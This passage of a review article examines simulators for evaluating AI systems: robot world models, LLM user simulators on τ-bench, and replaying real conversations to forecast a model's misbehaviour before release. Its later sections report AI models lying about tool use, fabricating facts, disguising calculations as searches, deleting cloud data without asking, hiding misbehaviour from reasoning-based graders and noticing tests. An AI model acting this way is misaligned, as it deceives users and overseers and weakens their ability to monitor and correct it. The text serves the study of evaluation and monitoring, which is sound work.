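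The team then damaged the reconstructed scenes to see when the choices would change. Adding holes or floating specks to the images reduced the number of correct choices from eight to seven, and reconstructing the scenes from fewer images reduced it to six in the worst case. The extra mistakes all came from the tape and cup tasks in the same scene. A small visual defect can easily reverse a simulated lead of only one run.

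Image quality did not reliably show which of the simulator's rankings to trust. Nishizawa and colleagues tried five ways of using image-quality scores to predict whether the simulator would choose the right policy, setting the threshold on two scenes and testing it on the third. The best method was right in 32 of 45 cases, fewer than the 35 that would have been right by assuming every ranking was reliable.

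One score did better at predicting whether all three rankings in a scene were correct, getting 13 of 15 cases right. But only three of the cases were original scenes, and the rest were altered versions of them. The quality scores also differed much more between scenes than between good and poor reconstructions of the same scene, so a threshold may mostly have distinguished one scene from another.

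### Learned world models

Someone has to supply a physics simulator with objects, their weights and rules of contact, whereas a world model learns from recordings how a scene changes. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to reproduce RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies based on real trials at many sites. Each simulated run started from the first camera images of a real trial, and the policy then responded to generated images for 30 seconds. A language model, GPT-4o, scored the resulting video from 0 to 5.

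Across eight policies and 4,186 simulated runs, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. By the approximate formula above, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is 0.94 to 0.998, which is still high. The evaluation took about 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. The correlation rose as the team added trials, which reduced the noise in each policy's score and covered a wider range of tasks and places.

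The scoring method affected the Spearman correlation. The 0-to-5 scale gives partial credit if the generated video breaks down after the robot has reached the right object, so that a policy doesn't fail because of the world model's mistake. The correlation was 0.922 with a simple success rate, and 0.862 when the judge kept the 0-to-5 scale but also used the wrist camera to decide whether the robot had succeeded. Generated objects were most likely to change shape or fall apart once the robot touched them, and the wrist images showed these errors most clearly.

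GPT-4o's scores were also too high. On about 100 videos that people also scored, its average was about one point above theirs, and it sometimes gave full marks when nothing in the scene had changed. Its scores would therefore be misleading as predictions of how often a robot will succeed, even if they rank the policies well.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places where large-scale robot tests are impractical, including a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. The team takes this as a sign that the method could help test policies safely before deployment there. But the leaderboard contains no trials from a spacecraft or a nuclear facility, so the high correlation shows only that changing the setting barely changed the simulated ranking. The real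 ranking might still change in those places, and a world model that failed to reproduce their special difficulties would give the same result.

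## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

A simulator for a customer-service assistant has to reproduce people, and developers usually use a language model, known as a user simulator, to do this. Two studies from 2026 gave the same tasks to real people and to simulated users. In both, the AI agent did better on average with most of the simulated users than with the real people. It is less clear how often this difference leads developers to choose the wrong agent.

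### How a benchmark uses a simulated customer

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the simulator receives written instructions describing a customer and what the customer wants, such as returning an air purifier. The agent under test never sees these instructions. It has the company's policies, a database, and tools for reading and changing the database. A run has four steps:

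1. The simulator writes the customer's first message.
2. The agent calls any tools it needs and replies.
3. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program checks whether the database is in the expected final state and whether the agent's messages contained the required information. The run succeeds only if both are true.

User simulators in such benchmarks write the user's messages, and in some they also rate the agent afterwards. τ-bench needs its simulator only to write messages, because its scorer follows a fixed rule. Unlike an unrealistic rating, which changes only the score, an unrealistic message can change the rest of the conversation.

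### People and 31 simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 crowd workers living in the United States. The workers played the customers in all 165 tasks and then answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups covered every task. The team also ran 31 language models as simulators on the same tasks and had models answer the survey. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

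The team combined the results into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour. For each behavioural measure, if M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H)/(M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, so it scores 48 for politeness. The fifth part sorts tasks into groups by difficulty, averages the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, and subtracts the average from 100. The last part does the same with differences in survey answers.

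| Part of the index | Examples of what it measures | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best simulator on this part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information pattern | How early and densely users give details | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
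| Task outcomes | Agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Whole index | | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 because the three groups differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, at 76.0. The widest gap was in communication style. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In the air purifier task, the person answered the agent's questions in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and took three.

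Simulated users also gave information too early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, while simulators politely suggested another approach. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a highest success rate of 77.8%.

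The ratings had a similar bias. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who used such ratings to choose between writing styles could therefore favour one that customers find robotic.

τ-bench's fixed rule doesn't capture people's opinions either. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule counted as failures. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order. But the rule also treats a correct refusal and a completed request as the same success, so its score can't show which of the two a customer received.

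The study tested simulators ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 families. Newer models may do better, though more capable models were not reliably better simulators in this study. GPT scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

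A higher index also doesn't guarantee more accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, the fourth-lowest of the 31, mostly because it did not write or behave like a customer. Yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with humans by an average of 8.1 percentage points, which is as close as the three human groups were to each other. GPT-5.1 ranked much higher on the index, but its gap was 17.2 points. Anyone forecasting success rates should look separately at the part of the index that measures them, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend.

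### Are simulated users always easier?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests two agents with different simulators could mistake a gap like this for a difference between the agents.

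The team then chose 18 tasks for people to try, three at each of six difficulty levels. They measured difficulty by the task's success rate, from 0% to 100%, over five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks.

The agent always failed on some tasks with simulated customers, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on those same tasks with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with the American participants. The simulator therefore seemed to underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

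The way tasks were selected explains part of this. If a task failed in all five simulated runs, its simulated success rate is 0%, so any success with a real person counts as an underestimate by the simulator. But a task with a true simulated success rate of 20% would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. This is the winner's curse in reverse, because tasks were selected for low scores and some of those scores were low by chance. Selection can't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, but that rate comes from 15 simulated runs and has a standard error of about 13 points.

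The team took equal numbers of tasks from each of six difficulty levels, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the simulator was about 5 points too optimistic. That average combines speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), whose results differed greatly. The errors in the table are the average gaps between simulated and human success rates across the six levels, in percentage points.

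| Age | Success, Standard American English | Error | Success, AAVE | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right, because errors at different levels cancelled out. For AAVE speakers, it was more than 10 points too high. The difference in success between the dialects remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for India, 15.6 for Kenya and 17.6 for Nigeria.

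The two studies agree that simulated customers are too polite and that, on average, agents do better with them than with people. Only Seshadri and colleagues found that agents do worse with simulated customers on the hardest tasks, at least partly because of how the researchers chose those tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their measure of task outcomes doesn't distinguish positive gaps from negative ones. We can't compare the size of the overestimate between the studies, because they used different agents and different mixtures of tasks.

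Part of the overestimate may also come from mistakes by the human participants. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers also misunderstand questions and leave out details, but the participants were acting from written instructions, and someone playing a part may forget a request that a customer with a real problem would remember. If so, the agent would do somewhat better with real customers than with these participants.

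Both studies have a more basic limitation for choosing a configuration, because each tested real people with only one agent and so measured the discrepancy for a single configuration. Customers who cooperate and give details early probably help some agents more than others, which could change how the agents rank.

### Would existing tests detect a bad simulator?

Developers who can't repeat every test with people need another way to check a simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the available metrics work. They used real sessions in which people and agents made things together, such as web apps, games and logos. They extracted a profile of each user, had a language model play that user with a new agent, and then repeated the simulation with a deliberate defect. A good metric should give the defective version a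 lower score.

They planted ten defects and grouped them by three levels at which a simulator can fail:

| Level | What should match real users | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ranking | The order in which users' reactions place the agents | Favours one agent; stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does |
| Population | The behaviour of users as a group | Approves broken work; stops early; states every requirement at the start |
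| Individual trace | One user's goal, requirements and manner | Pursues another goal; forgets requirements; changes writing style; helps the agent debug; changes language |

The team tested metrics from three earlier projects. SimulatorArena compares simulated users' messages and ratings with those of people, VISTA checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its description, and SWE-Together checks whether a simulated user preserves a recorded programmer's intent. A set of metrics counted as detecting a defect if at least one of its scores reliably fell. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects, and VISTA detected five.

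None of the three detected the simulated user that favoured one agent, although this defect affects which agent a developer chooses. Such a user can have the right goal and a natural writing style, so metrics computed on individual conversations reveal few problems. VISTA also gave higher scores to users who approved broken work. In comparisons between groups of 100 conversations, its metrics scored the defective group higher at least 99% of the time. Choosing a simulator by these scores would therefore give a developer a less critical one.

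Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own metrics, which cover all three levels and detected all ten defects. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team chose the defects and designed the metrics for the same kinds of failure, whereas the earlier projects had other purposes. The new metrics still need a test on defects that someone else chooses. Some detections were also narrow. The defect of favouring one agent lowered the new measure of ranking agreement by 0.04, enough to count as a detection, while SimulatorArena's measure fell by 0.03 and narrowly missed.

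The new population metrics failed to detect simulated users who stopped too early. The ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real people did, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic on average and raised the population score, even though they had less chance to inspect the work. Of the new metrics, only the trace-level ones detected the problem, and SWE-Together's metrics detected it more clearly. The population metrics detected users who approved broken work only when everyone in the group did so, not when half did.

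The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did poorly too. One of the faults the index is supposed to measure is stating every requirement at the start. When all the users in a group did this, the index ranked a normal group above them only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The index may work better on customer-service conversations, for which its designers chose its word lists and patterns.

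The team then used the new metrics to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. At the ranking level, they ranked nine agents by simulated users' reactions and compared that order with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. Sonnet 5, Terra and Luna are language models that play users based on profiles the team extracted, while MIMESIS-9B's developers trained it to act as a user.

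| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual trace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at every level, because doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at another. A simulated group can produce the right proportion of complaints even if the wrong users are complaining. A simulated user can also repeat one person's requirements accurately but fail to identify which agent met them. In one example, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent made the image files, while another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, and the simulated user called both results "perfect".

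A developer choosing between agents would care most about the first column, where the SimulatorArena simulator did best. It put about six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, compared with about ten for the Sonnet 5 simulator, which has the highest overall score. That is a small difference for nine agents. A single language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its preferences could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

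Scores for individual conversations also need caution, because a recording doesn't show how the user would have responded to a different agent. In another session, the real user chose "alternate history" as the topic of a channel, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The new metrics counted this as a major change of goal, while VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks. But the simulated conversation had already diverged from the recorded one, and the real user might also have chosen another topic from the new suggestions.

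### Making simulated users more realistic

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The new prompt also made the simulator worse at predicting the agent's success, with the average gap in success rates growing from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues found that narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness, reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator represented worst.

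*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other methods, including retrieving relevant text for each reply and training the model on human conversations. Training alone is not enough. The four specially trained models in the τ-bench study scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the best general-purpose models. Agents also did worse with them than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

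Training on people doing the same kind of task looks more promising. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google dataset of more than 4,000 conversations between people and an AI clothes-shopping assistant. The researchers sent some participants to a helpful assistant and others to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and searched poorly, without telling them. Participants later reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

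One study compared three simulators. The first had only general instructions, the second also saw similar human conversations before each reply, and the third was a Gemini model trained on the human conversations. The last two were closer to people on measures such as message length and how often they accepted a recommendation. A classifier still recognised nearly all the simulated conversations, partly by their perfect grammar. This difference in grammar matters little if it doesn't affect how the agent performs.

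In a more useful test, the researchers gave the second and third simulators only conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had done, while the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. A search over configurations needs simulators that respond realistically to unfamiliar agents, because it will try agents that behave differently from the one in the simulator's data. But the two assistants were far apart in quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulators could distinguish between two fairly good ones.

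### Does a simulated user reward a better agent?

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested a smaller difference in quality, using recordings of programmers working with coding agents. Their simulator first extracts what the programmer wanted, what counted as success, and what led the programmer to make each request. After every message from a new agent, it does three things:

1. It judges the agent's work against the programmer's criteria.
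2. It updates a list of which requests the agent has met, which remain open, and which no longer apply.
3. It chooses the next request or objection and writes it in the programmer's style.

If the real programmer objected because the recorded agent saved changes too early, the simulated programmer should raise that objection only if the new agent also saves too early. To test this, the team identified actions that the real programmers had objected to or reversed in 89 recorded sessions. They told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent should usually get a better result.

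The score for each session was

s × (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the programmer's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated programmers sent after the first one. Suppose the agent meets 80% of the goals and the real programmer sent five further messages. The score is 1.2 if the simulated programmer needs only three, but 0.48 if it needs nine.

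The table compares this test with a more common one, which measures how similar each simulated reply is to the real programmer's. The first two simulators received the same goals and criteria as SWE-WhatIf, and SWE-Together used a script based on the programmer's recorded messages.

| Simulator | Similarity to real replies, 0–100 | How often the better agent won |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and criteria only | 26.3 | 55.1% |
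| SWE-Interact, a terse colleague | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was clearly above the 50% expected by chance. SWE-Together's replies were almost as realistic, but it was much worse at distinguishing between the agents. When an agent did something new, no scripted message fitted, so its simulated programmer often accepted the work or told the agent to continue. At least one such passive reply appeared in 96.1% of its sessions, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf. But in about half of its sessions, SWE-WhatIf asked for extra work that the real programmer had never requested.

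The result is encouraging, but nobody knows how close the 66.3% win rate is to what real programmers would have produced. Language models also judged how similar the replies were and whether the agent had met its goals. The better agent in this test avoided mistakes that a programmer had already complained about, so the simulator had a recorded reaction to work from. A new configuration may make mistakes that nobody in the recordings encountered, and the simulator would then have no recorded reaction to use in predicting how much a programmer would mind.

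## Can replayed conversations predict behaviour after release?

A developer can reuse messages that real people have written instead of simulating users. OpenAI takes conversations people had with an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has a new model write its own. It uses this method, called deployment simulation, to estimate before release how often the new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared these estimates with what happened after three releases. When a behaviour became much more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. But in the main test, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

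### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
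4. Freeze the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the language model that grades them, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked an older model for a train time and then told it to check the answer online. The replay keeps both of the user's messages and the older model's first answer, and the candidate writes a new reply to the second message. If the candidate claims to have checked but never used the search tool, the grader counts one case of misbehaviour.

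Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X's replies to prefixes from model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 replies to people who were talking to GPT-5.2. The rate of misbehaviour in the replay corresponds to S(θ) and the rate after release to V(θ), though lower values are now better.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with reasoning models of the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. All were rare. The most common in GPT-5.4 occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and five occurred in fewer than ten.

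The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts came close to being real predictions. The team registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

### Did the forecasts beat a guess of no change?

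For a forecast rate p and a real rate q, the multiplicative error is

error = max(p/q, q/p)

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A ratio suits rare behaviour because a rise from 1 to 5 per 100,000 is fivefold but only 0.004 percentage points. To avoid dividing by zero, the team estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) when K of N replies show the behaviour.

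OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5×, but the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool to do a calculation while presenting it as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error |
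|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking suggested that the behaviour had almost disappeared, but the real rate more than tripled.

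Over the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly reflects how much the categories differ from one another, much as weak candidates raise the correlations in robot studies. A model series that fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists will probably still do so in the next version. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

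The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat this guess of no change. It scored each forecast by its log loss,

−[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

where q is now the share of sampled replies that the grader flagged. The score is lowest, on average, when the forecast equals the true rate. The simulation did better than the guess in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.6567, which means that randomly swapping the two methods' scores would make the simulation look at least this good about 66% of the time.

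The average depends heavily on a few categories because the log loss gives more weight to common behaviours. Lying about tools helped the simulation's score about as much as fabricated facts hurt it, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A better forecast for calculator hacking could have changed the sign of the average, though the result would not necessarily have been significant. An earlier analysis gave p = 0.20, but it used a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which made the guess of no change look worse than it was.

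The other comparison was with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, which the company already used in its safety reports. To turn these prompts into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' scores on the prompts to their real rates. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the real results, so it doesn't treat this result as confirmatory. With the forecasts from before the release, the same test gave p = 0.13.

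### Large and small changes

Developers may care more about whether a behaviour will become more common than about its exact rate. To predict this, the team replays conversations with both the old and new models and compares the simulated rates. An error that multiplies both rates by the same factor doesn't affect which is higher, much as an error shared by all configurations doesn't affect their ranking. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation underestimated both rates but still predicted the rise.

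| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real change of at least 1.5×, nine comparable categories | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller real change, same nine categories | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Real change of at least 1.5×, all tracked categories | 84% | not available |

Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were in the extremism category. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction, and the study counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven of ten, a smaller gap than in the headline figures.

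The 1.5× threshold also depends on results that nobody has before release. Comparing forecasts only in categories that meet it favours the simulation, because a guess of no change is wrong by at least 1.5× there by definition. The GPT-5.4 forecasts had a smaller error than that guess in eight of these 11 categories, but in only three of the nine with smaller changes.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that the rates of eight behaviours would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the forecast direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common although the forecasts implied that they would become rarer.

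### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If r stands for the rate of a behaviour, then

r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)]

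The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. In the first bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so apart from noise, any difference comes from the replay environment. In the second bracket, the model and the environment are the same, but the prefixes come from different sources.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the replay environment halves the rate of a behaviour, while the older conversations raise it by half. The forecast is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate. That is an error of 1.33×, smaller than either separate error (2× and 1.5×). A developer who corrected only the smaller error would make the forecast worse, lowering it to 0.5 of the real rate.

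The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must have made calculator hacking appear at least eight times too rare. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the real product's. It has since corrected this.

This is fairly good news, because a developer can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. But prefix error depends on how people will use a model they don't yet have. It was modest here, but people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2.

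OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, gives the environment error for a newer version of the simulation. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations produced a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real rates, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Without that check, the low environment error doesn't show that the forecasts have improved.

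### Do rates stay constant after release?

The real rate of a behaviour also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, but the largest changes came with new models.

Some of this variation is unrelated to users, because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during the deployments and the weekly samples are small for such rare behaviour. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 27,000 conversations per week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and chance alone could easily halve or double that number.

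Even so, the results suggest using prefixes from the last few weeks before a release. The team sampled from a longer period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but later concluded that recent conversations might have worked better. The variation also makes "the real rate" less definite than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, the term refers to the rate between days 7 and 21 after release.

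### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. By the time of a replay, many of these will have changed. Giving the candidate access to the live systems would be dangerous, since an unreleased model might delete data or leak secrets, the very harms that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the response that each tool would have given. This tool simulator had four aids:

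- The original conversation, so that an identical call can get an identical response, including failures such as a lost connection. This helps less if the candidate takes a very different approach.
- The code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

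The team tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of work that GPT-5.4 had done. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the real and simulated versions in random order and had to identify the real one. With all four aids, it wrongly chose the simulated version in 49.5% of cases, up from 11.6%. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would do so 50% of the time.

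Near-parity shows only that this judge could not distinguish the versions. The team had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the judge, so the simulator may suit that judge especially well. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for later models, the simulated version won about 42% of the time.

A convincing replay can also give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. According to the study, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If the simulator left out a kind of failure that affects one task in a thousand, the judge would rarely have a chance to notice, but the replay might miss most of the serious misbehaviour. Comparing the replayed and real rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

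Later releases give some evidence that the method can predict an agent's behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found increases of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of the same model, so this was easier than forecasting from its predecessor's conversations alone.

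For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 Codex tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's replies for misbehaviour at this level or above, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both models had the same true rate, a split this uneven would occur only a few times in 10,000. However, the grader relies on a model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Part of the drop may therefore be due to misbehaviour the grader missed. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra also more often mentioned being tested, a problem the next section covers.

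### Rare failures and imperfect graders

A replay can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 9.5% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare but severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but they haven't tried it.

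Comparing failure rates takes many replies even when the rates are well above this floor. A developer would need about 780,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 replies at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the models' failures are independent. Choosing between 50 system prompts this way would take about 39 million replies. Replays are therefore better suited to checking one or two finalists than to guiding a search, unless the behaviour is much more common.

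It is harder to evaluate whether replays can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, because few examples exist. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team reports that its audit of a replay would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Assuming that its audit finds everything that appears at least ten times, the team concludes that no new misbehaviour was that common.

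Errors in the graders are hard to detect because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If a grader misses half of all cases in both, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate. False alarms also matter when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for five of the categories in GPT-5.4. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

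### What do old conversations leave out?

A replay normally produces only one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would respond. If the candidate gives worse advice that leads to a long argument, the replay won't include the argument. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, though it still regards this as a possible area for improvement.

The older model also wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix. Replay therefore can't show a candidate gradually becoming too intimate with a user over 20 messages, because the candidate writes only the last one. The measured prefix error includes this effect, so the effect was not large for GPT-5.4 in these categories. It could be larger for a candidate that differs more from the older model.

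Old conversations also contain no requests for features that a release introduces, such as managing a user's calendar. The main study left out business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Its rates may not apply to any of these.

### Can outsiders repeat the test?

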